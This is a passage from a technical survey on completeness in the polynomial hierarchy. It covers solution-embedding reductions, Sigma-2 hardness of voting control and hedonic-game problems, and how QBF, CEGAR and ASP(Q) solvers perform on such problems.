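Fitzsimmons and colleagues repeated a chain of reductions from NP one level higher, for Sigma-2. Berit Johannes had proposed a general way to do this in a 2011 doctoral thesis. Christoph Grüne and Lasse Wulf turned the idea into theorems that covered 25 classical problems and gave more than 70 new completeness results for Sigma-2 and Sigma-3. With Johannes and James Orlin, they then extended the theorems to every level of the polynomial hierarchy and to PSPACE in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems*.

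The theorems treat a solution as a set of elements from some universe. For satisfiability, the elements can be the variables, and a solution is the set of variables that a satisfying assignment makes true. For vertex cover, the elements are the vertices, and a solution is a cover of at most t vertices.

An ordinary reduction turns an instance I into an instance I′ with the same answer. It is solution-embedding if it also maps each element of the old universe U to an element of its own in the new universe, by a map f such that

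{f(S) : S is a solution of I} = {T ∩ f(U) : T is a solution of I′}.

So every old solution extends to a new one, and every new solution becomes an old one if we ignore the added elements.

The textbook reduction from satisfiability to vertex cover has this property. It produces the graph from the section on election control without s and the spare vertices, so each clause has a triangle. For the running formula, the graph has 13 vertices and t = 8. The map f sends each variable to the vertex for its positive literal. F has one satisfying assignment, x = 0 and y = 1, so its only solution is {y}. The graph has three covers of eight vertices, which differ only in the third triangle. All three contain y but not x, so each reduces to {y}.

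Satisfiability is complete under such reductions, because Stephen Cook's original proof has a variable for each element of a solution. The reductions also compose, so a new proof can start from any problem on the list.

Some NP-complete problems are not complete under solution-embedding reductions. In the problem of splitting numbers into two sets with equal sums, either set counts as a solution, so the complement of a solution is also a solution. Satisfiability lacks this symmetry, so no solution-embedding reduction from satisfiability to this problem exists. If a solution must contain the last number, the symmetry disappears and the problem is complete. Grüne, Johannes, Orlin and Wulf prove completeness for 26 problems, and their companion website lists 54.

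### What the theorems say about games

In an adversarial selection game, the universe is divided into k parts, and two players take turns choosing any subset of the next part. The player who moves last wins if the chosen elements form a solution. For satisfiability, this amounts to evaluating a quantified Boolean formula with k quantifier blocks. By the theorem, deciding whether the first player can win is Sigma-k-complete for every problem on the list, or PSPACE-complete if k is unlimited.

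In the vertex-cover game for the running formula, the first player decides only whether the vertex x is in the cover. The second player decides about the other 12 vertices and tries to complete a cover of size at most eight. This is impossible if the first player includes x, but if the first player leaves it out, the second wins with any of the three covers. In the general proof, each player likewise uses f to copy moves between the two games, and the last player decides about all the added elements.

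In an interdiction problem, an attacker may block a limited number of elements and wants every solution to contain a blocked one. Deciding whether the attacker can succeed is Sigma-2-complete for every problem on the list. The proof is harder because blocking can only force a variable to be false. Each variable is therefore paired with a second one, and blocking one of the two sets the original variable's value. The attacker can block only as many elements as there are pairs, so blocking both elements of one pair leaves another pair untouched, which the opponent can exploit. This repeats step 5, but researchers need to do it only once for each kind of game, using satisfiability. The reductions then transfer the result to all the other problems.

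### How far they reach into social choice

Some voting questions fit directly. The designed rule for voting in sequence is the selection game on satisfiability, with ballots in place of subsets. Interdiction also applies to Kemeny elections, because feedback arc set is on the list. Suppose an attacker may declare a limited number of majority preferences binding, and wants every ranking that respects them to have a total above t. The interdiction theorem and McGarvey's construction together imply that deciding whether the attacker can succeed is Sigma-2-complete. This conclusion is inferred from the two constructions and does not appear in the lifting papers.

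Control is different because deleting a candidate changes the instance. Grüne, Johannes, Orlin and Wulf warn about this difference for vertex cover, where forbidding a vertex makes small covers harder to find but deleting it along with its edges makes them easier to find. An attacker who wants to prevent small covers therefore gains nothing by deleting vertices, so the problem is in coNP. Fitzsimmons and colleagues' version is Sigma-2-complete because it asks whether a vertex belongs to a minimum cover, and each deletion can change that minimum.

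The theorems above define solutions by a fixed limit t, so they cannot certify a minimum that changes. *Linear Objective Problems* (Grüne, Orlin and Wulf, 2026) addresses part of this gap. A solution-embedding reduction can preserve all the feasible solutions and still change which of them are optimal, so the paper uses "tight" reductions, which also preserve the threshold that identifies the optimal ones. It applies them to min-max regret, where someone must choose a solution knowing only a range for each cost, and wants to limit how far the solution's cost could exceed the best available. The min-max regret version of a problem is Sigma-2-complete whenever satisfiability has a tight reduction to the original problem, which gives completeness for more than 50 further problems.

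A chair in a Kemeny election faces a similar benchmark, since the best ranking with the favourite first must score as well as the best ranking overall. But the chair changes the set of candidates, whereas in the regret problem only the costs vary. Judging from the definitions, the regret theorem therefore does not seem to cover control, though tight reductions look like a natural starting point for a theorem that would.

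Votes between two outcomes appear to lie further outside the theorems, though this is again an inference. The proof for selection games depends on giving all the added elements to the last player. In the vertex-cover game above, the first player controls only one of the 13 vertices. A vote could be treated as a game in which the proposer chooses one partition, the opponent chooses another, and the pair is a solution if the second beats the first. But in the popularity game for the same formula, the proposer must place all 25 agents, and most possible partitions encode no value of x.

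## What completeness implies for practical algorithms, and what it does not

Many organisations routinely use general-purpose solvers for NP-complete problems such as timetabling and delivery planning. They translate the problem into a propositional formula for a SAT solver, or into an integer program (a list of linear inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers). A proof of Sigma-2-completeness implies limits on such translations, but it concerns only the worst inputs and adds nothing to what NP-hardness already implied about polynomial time.

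### What a completeness proof rules out

| What one might want for a Sigma-2-complete problem | Possible for all inputs only if |
|---|---|
| A polynomial-time algorithm | P = NP |
| A polynomial-time translation into one SAT instance or one integer program | NP = Sigma-2 |
| A polynomial-time algorithm that may call a SAT solver | Delta-2 = Sigma-2 |
| A polynomial-time translation into one QBF with two blocks | no condition: it always exists |

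A Sigma-2-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm exactly when P = NP. Such an algorithm would give one for every problem in NP, since Sigma-2 contains NP, and if P = NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy collapses to P. Peters reports that Woeginger compared NP-complete problems to rotten eggs and Sigma-2-complete ones to radioactive thallium, which exaggerates the difference if the question is whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

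Unlimited time to design a circuit for all elections of a given size makes no difference either. If satisfiability has polynomial-size circuits, so does every Sigma-2 problem, because one circuit can replace "for every Y" and another can then replace "there exists an X". Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that such circuits for satisfiability would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level.

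Unlike NP-completeness, Sigma-2-completeness rules out a polynomial-time translation into a single propositional formula, unless NP = Sigma-2. If such a translation preserved the answer to every instance, a satisfying assignment would be a short proof of "yes". The problem would then be in NP, and so would all of Sigma-2, since every problem in Sigma-2 reduces to it. The same argument covers integer programs, because an integer program with any solution has one of polynomial length. Grüne and Wulf therefore warn that conventional integer programming fails for the second-level problems they study. For Boolean hedonic games, the argument means that no polynomial-time algorithm can produce a formula whose satisfying assignments are exactly the strict-core-stable partitions, unless NP = Sigma-2.

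The time needed to produce the formula matters, as well as its length. For every election, either the formula "true" or the formula "false" gives the right answer, but finding out which one requires solving the problem.

Calling a SAT solver repeatedly does not remove the difficulty. A polynomial-time algorithm can make only polynomially many calls, each with a formula of polynomial length, so any problem it decides is in Delta-2. If that problem is Sigma-2-complete, then Sigma-2 equals Delta-2. Delta-2 is closed under complement, because an algorithm can reverse its final answer, so Sigma-2 would also equal Pi-2 and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Endriss and colleagues started from this fact when they looked for agendas that a few solver calls can check. Peters expects that finding a core-stable partition will take exponentially many calls, but completeness alone implies only that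 polynomially many are not enough, unless the hierarchy collapses.

Completeness theorems describe how difficulty grows with the size of the input, so they do not show that any single input is hard. Grüne and Wulf repeat an example of Woeginger's, a small optimisation problem from social choice that Kurz and Napel posed as a challenge to operations researchers in 2016. Nobody had solved it when Grüne and Wulf wrote. The example illustrates how badly existing tools can do, but its difficulty does not follow from any completeness theorem.

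A single SAT call is enough if the formula may be exponentially long. To decide whether ∃X ∀Y not-F(X, Y) is true, one writes a copy of not-F for each possible assignment to Y and joins the copies with "and". In the running example, not-F(x, 0) is always true and not-F(x, 1) simplifies to x, so the expanded formula simplifies to x, which is satisfied by x = 1. If Y contains 30 variables, the expansion has more than a billion copies.

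### Refinement: writing only the copies that matter

Most of those copies may be unnecessary. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) adds a copy only after a proposed X has failed against it. Edmund Clarke and colleagues developed the method for checking hardware and software designs, and Janota, Klieber, Marques-Silva and Clarke adapted it to quantified formulas in *Solving QBF with Counterexample Guided Refinement* (2016). With two blocks, the loop keeps a list of replies, which is empty at first:

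1. Use a SAT solver to find an X for which every reply on the list makes F false. If there is none, the statement is false.
2. Use the solver to find a Y that makes F true together with this X. If there is none, the statement is true.
3. Add this Y to the list and return to step 1.

For F(x, y) = (x or y) and (not-x or not-y) and (not-x or y), the loop might run as follows:

| Call | Question to the solver | Answer |
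|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there any x? | x = 0 |
| 2 | Is there a y that makes F(0, y) true? | y = 1 |
| 3 | Is there an x that makes F(x, 1) false? | x = 1 |
| 4 | Is there a y that makes F(1, y) true? | no |

The statement is true, and the loop did not need to examine the reply y = 0. If the solver had proposed x = 1 first, two calls would have been enough.

Each new reply defeats an X that no earlier reply defeats, so neither an X nor a Y can occur twice. With n outer and m inner variables, the list therefore has at most 2ⁿ or 2ᵐ replies, whichever is smaller. It can get that long even for an easy question. Let F be true exactly when Y matches X in every variable. The opponent always wins by copying X, but each reply excludes only one X, so with 20 variables in each block the loop collects 1,048,576 replies before it stops.

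Some solvers avoid this by generalising. *The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026) describes qfun, which uses machine learning to turn the replies seen so far into a rule for choosing Y. If the rule is "set Y equal to X", substituting it into not-F gives a formula that no X satisfies, so the solver is done.

For group decisions, the replies are the challengers. In an additive hedonic game, the list would contain blocking groups, and the next partition must give at least one member of each listed group as much as that group would. One group can exclude a great many partitions this way. In the ten-agent game for the strict core, the partition for x = 0 fails against the group {q, c₁, c₂, c₃, not-x, y}. The solver may then propose only partitions in which not-x has its goal or all five other members have theirs.

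An integer-programming solver can run the same loop by adding inequalities as needed. This does not contradict the limit on translations, because nobody writes the complete program in advance and the number of rounds may be exponential.

Majority votes over CP-nets are a worse fit. In these votes, a reply consists of a challenger and improving sequences that lead to it from the proposed package. Used exactly as given, those sequences apply only to that starting package, so the reply excludes only one candidate.

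### Saturation

Answer set programming (ASP) is another way to state such problems. The user writes if-then rules about a set of atoms, and a solver looks for answer sets. An answer set satisfies all the rules, and no smaller subset of it does. (The solver evaluates any condition of the form "not a" on the whole set before it looks for smaller ones.) When rules may have "or" in their conclusions, this language can express every Sigma-2 problem. For the running formula, the rules can be:

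- The set contains x or not-x.
- The set contains y or not-y.
- If a clause of F is false, the set contains "fail". This gives three rules, with the conditions "not-x and not-y", "x and y" and "x and not-y".
- If the set contains "fail", it contains both y and not-y.
- A set without "fail" is not allowed (a "not" condition).

For x = 1, the set {x, y, not-y, fail} satisfies every rule. Any smaller set that did so would have to omit "fail", but x together with either y or not-y requires "fail", so this is an answer set. For x = 0, the corresponding set {not-x, y, not-y, fail} is not an answer set, because its subset {not-x, y} satisfies the first four groups of rules. That subset is not an answer set either, because it lacks "fail". The program therefore has exactly one answer set, which encodes x = 1.

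The search for smaller sets implements the quantifier "for every y". The set contains both values of y, so any reply can appear as a smaller set. This technique is called saturation because it fills up the set.

### The Kemeny experiment of 2018

Fitzsimmons and colleagues used saturation to encode the problem of control by adding candidates in Kemeny elections. One part of their program guesses which candidates the chair adds and a ranking with the favourite on top. Another part guesses a rival ranking, and saturation ensures that no rival has a smaller total.

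The program was tested on every election in PrefLib, a public library of real preference data, with complete rankings and at least four candidates. In each election, the first candidate was the favourite and the last fifth of the candidates were held back. The chair could add up to a third of the candidates held back. With limits of one hour and 16 GB of memory, the solver, Clingo, settled 114 of the 215 cases. It ran out of memory on 56 and out of time on 45.

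Clingo replaces every general rule with all its concrete instances before it starts to search, and even with about ten candidates the resulting program could be too large to handle. Running times also varied widely. One case with 14 candidates and nine voters took under four seconds, while another with nine candidates and 146 voters took six minutes.

These figures reflect the encoding more than the difficulty of the problem. With 11 registered candidates and three in reserve, there are at most eight sets of candidates to add. For each set, a simple algorithm can find the best Kemeny ranking using a table that stores the best total for every subset of the candidates, at most 16,384 in all. It computes each entry by trying each member of the subset in first place and looking up the best total for the rest. An ordinary computer can do this for all eight sets in seconds, so a failure on ten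 candidates is not evidence that Sigma-2-completeness makes control hard in small elections.

### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

A newer language, ASP(Q), makes saturation unnecessary by allowing quantifiers over answer sets. One program describes the proposer's moves, a second describes the opponent's, and a third checks the result. For the running formula, the first would choose x, the second would choose y, and the third would reject every pair that makes F true. Kemeny control would also fit this form. The first program would choose a set of candidates to add and a ranking, and the second would choose a rival ranking.

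According to Alviano, Cuteri and colleagues (2026), current ASP(Q) solvers either translate the whole problem into a QBF or use refinement. CASPER, the first to use refinement, handles programs with at most two quantifiers and calls Clingo for both moves and countermoves. *2-ASP(Q) Solving Based on CEGAR* (Cuteri, Mazzotta and Ricca, 2026) reports that CASPER consistently outperformed the earlier solvers on second-level benchmarks.

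An extended version can also handle moves that must be optimal. Cuteri, Mazzotta and Ricca (2026), in *2-ASP(Q) programs with weak constraints*, tested it with limits of 800 seconds and 8 GB:

| Problem | Instances | Solved by CASPER | Solved by a QBF-based solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max clique, yes-or-no version | 225 | 225 | cannot run it |
| Min-max clique, best value | 45 | 44 | 5 |
| Clique colouring of random graphs | 420 | 370 | not tested |
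| Most probable explanation, graph colouring | 94 | 11 | 25 |

CASPER solved all 225 yes-or-no instances of min-max clique in about 15 minutes total, which is striking because the hardness proof for fractional hedonic games reduces from that problem. The last row of the table shows the opposite ranking, so neither approach is always better.

Clique colouring asks for a colouring of a graph's vertices in which no maximal clique has only one colour. A solver that enumerated all possibilities solved no instance with more than 30 vertices, while CASPER solved instances with up to 120. CASPER took longer on sparse graphs than on dense ones because sparse graphs have more maximal cliques and therefore more possible counterexamples.

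The QBF Gallery tests solvers on formulas with any number of blocks. In 2026 each solver had 900 seconds and 8 GB per formula. Peyrer and Pulina report these results:

| Form of the body | Formulas | Solved by the winner | Solved by at least one eligible solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNF | 306 | 154 | 188 |
| Other | 376 | 222 | 297 |

The proportions understate what the solvers can do in general, because the organisers discarded any newly submitted formula that every solver could handle. Raising the memory limit to 128 GB made little difference, but simplifying the formulas first helped more. A preprocessor called Bloqqer solved 34 of the CNF formulas by itself and increased the number solved by one version of the solver DepQBF from 140 to 166.

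Even among formulas with two quantifier blocks, difficulty varied widely. In a preliminary run of 300 seconds, at least one solver solved each of the 66 submitted formulas about probabilistic reasoning, but no solver solved nine of the 20 about differences between software configurations. The configuration formulas are far larger, but Peyrer and Pulina found no strong correlation between difficulty and the number of variables, clauses or quantifier blocks across all the CNF families.

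The Gallery also includes clique colouring, on graphs built to be hard. Half of the 20 solver configurations solved only the smallest of four graphs. This is compatible with CASPER's success on random graphs, since worst-case hardness requires only that some inputs be hard.

A wrong answer from a solver can be riskier than no answer. In a competition, six of 19 solver configurations reported that one Connect Four formula was false, although a proof produced with DepQBF showed that it was true. The organisers disqualified all six, including one that had solved more CNF formulas than the winner. A solver used to certify that an election is safe from control should therefore produce a proof that a separate program can check.

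The organisers of the 2025 QBF workshop wrote in a *Call for submissions* on the Proof Complexity mailing list that QBF solvers, unlike SAT solvers, generally do not scale well enough for practical industrial problems. But applications are appearing. Lagniez (2025) combines refinement with a SAT solver for assumption-based argumentation, where conclusions depend on assumptions that other arguments can attack. *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (2026) applies ASP(Q) to databases whose entries contradict one another. None of the benchmark families in the CASPER tests or the Gallery comes from voting.

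### Typical elections

A completeness proof constructs very particular elections. The proof for deleting candidates under Kemeny's rule turns a formula with two variables into an election with 34 candidates and 162 voters, in which pairs of voters cancel each other out on almost every comparison between candidates. The problem may be much easier when voters have similar views.

Suppose there is a true order of 20 candidates, and each voter independently ranks any given pair correctly with probability at least 0.8. With 300 voters, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent votes, gives a probability of at most about 0.00002 that two thirds or fewer of them rank a given pair correctly. There are 190 pairs, so the chance that this happens for any pair is below half a per cent. If it happens for none, Madarasi's theorem about large majorities applies, so in this model control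 by deleting candidates almost always reduces to counting the candidates ranked above the favourite.

The calculation depends on strong agreement. It does not cover an electorate split into opposing camps, or one where the front-runners are nearly tied.

### Few candidates, voters or issues

If the number of candidates is small, integer programming works again. For example, suppose the chair can delete voters in a Kemeny election with four candidates, where there are only 24 possible votes. Each of the six rankings with the favourite on top gets its own program with 24 variables, one for the number of copies of each vote that the chair deletes. A ranking's total is a linear expression in these variables, so 23 inequalities are enough to ensure that no other ranking does better. One more inequality limits how many votes the chair can delete.

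The quantifier "for every ranking" has become a list of 23 conditions. Hendrik Lenstra proved in the 1980s that integer programs with a fixed number of variables can be solved in polynomial time, so this type of control can also be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of candidates. The method is practical only for small numbers of candidates, since ten would need more than 3.6 million variables. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra listed the complexity of the general problem as open.

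Having few voters helps less reliably. It makes candidate control easy under some of the rules that Chen and colleagues studied, but under Kemeny's rule the problem remains Sigma-2-complete with four voters if the chair may delete only certain candidates.

Voting over CP-nets is Sigma-2-hard even with six voters, but it is manageable when there are few issues. Ten binary issues give 1,024 packages and about a million ordered pairs of packages. A computer can follow improving flips to find each voter's preferences between packages, then count the votes for every pair.

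### Single-peaked preferences

Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be ordered along a line, for example from left to right, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are to either side of the voter's favourite. Such preferences produce no majority cycles. In *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections*, Felix Brandt, Markus Brill, Edith Hemaspaandra and Lane Hemaspaandra proved that an algorithm can then find Kemeny and Dodgson winners in polynomial time.

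Control by deleting voters becomes a subtraction under Kemeny's rule. Since there are no majority cycles, some ranking agrees with every strict majority, and the rankings that do so are exactly the Kemeny consensuses. So p wins if and only if no candidate beats p in a majority vote. Only voters whose favourite is to the left of p can prefer a candidate on the left to p, and all of them prefer p's left-hand neighbour. The same is true on the right. If L voters have their favourite to the left of p, R to the right, and C have p as their favourite, then p wins exactly when

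L ≤ R + C and R ≤ L + C.

If L is too large, the chair has to delete L − R − C voters from the left. With 60 voters on the left, 30 on the right and 10 for p, the chair has to delete 20.

One voter can break this structure. In the three-voter cycle used to introduce weak Condorcet winners, the voters with a > b > c and b > c > a are single-peaked on the line a, b, c. The third voter, with c > a > b, is not, and no other order of the alternatives makes all three voters single-peaked.

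Other natural restrictions do not help. For example, Peters's hardness proof for additive hedonic games covers symmetric games in which each agent cares about at most ten others. For Boolean games, he shows that the strict core stays hard even if every goal is a disjunction of terms with at most three literals each.

### A small parameter and a SAT solver

*The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* (2013) proposes relaxing the requirement that a translation into SAT run in polynomial time. The translation may take exponential time in some number k that is small in practice, as long as it takes polynomial time in the size of the whole input. The results on agenda safety use this approach.

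The number of inner variables in a quantified formula is an example of a good parameter. If a formula has k inner variables, fully expanding it gives 2ᵏ copies of F, however many outer variables there are. With ten inner variables, a single SAT call on 1,024 copies is enough.

A limit on how many variables may be true is less useful. If exactly k out of n variables must be true, the number of choices grows roughly as nᵏ for small k. A chair who may delete at most five of 99 rivals has about 75 million options, far more than the 32 subsets of five given candidates. *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* bases its hardness theory on formulas with such a limit on either the outer or the inner block.

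Lower bounds for parameterized algorithms can also lose their support when the hypothesis behind them is refuted. Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis argued that no algorithm for the core of additive games could be much faster than their double-exponential one, but they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Anthropic and OpenAI refuted in November 2026. Their argument therefore no longer rules out a much faster algorithm.

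### Approximate answers and weaker goals

Finding a good ranking is easier than finding the best one, because some vote in any election has a Kemeny total of at most twice the minimum. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two votes is at most the sum of their distances to the best ranking r. If r has total T and there are n voters, the totals of the n votes add up to at most 2nT, so at least one of them is no larger than 2T.

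An approximately optimal ranking does not determine who wins, or whether a chair can change the winner. In the earlier example with candidates a, b, c and d, the best ranking has a total of 6, and the best ranking with d on top has a total of 11. The ranking with d on top is therefore within a factor of two of the best, although a majority prefers each of the other candidates to d.

One can relax the stability requirement by making blocking harder. In CP-net voting, if only a unanimous vote can replace a package, any voter's favourite package is stable and easy to find. Committee elections don't need this relaxation, because an algorithm can always find a committee in the core, even though checking whether a given committee is in the core is hard.

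Another option is to consider only individual moves. A partition is Nash-stable if no agent would rather be alone or join another group in the partition. With n agents there are at most n² moves to check, so quantifying over every group no longer raises the problem a level in the polynomial hierarchy, and Peters notes that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete. One SAT call can therefore decide it, and he expects this to be practical in many cases. However, several agents may still gain by leaving a Nash-stable partition together.
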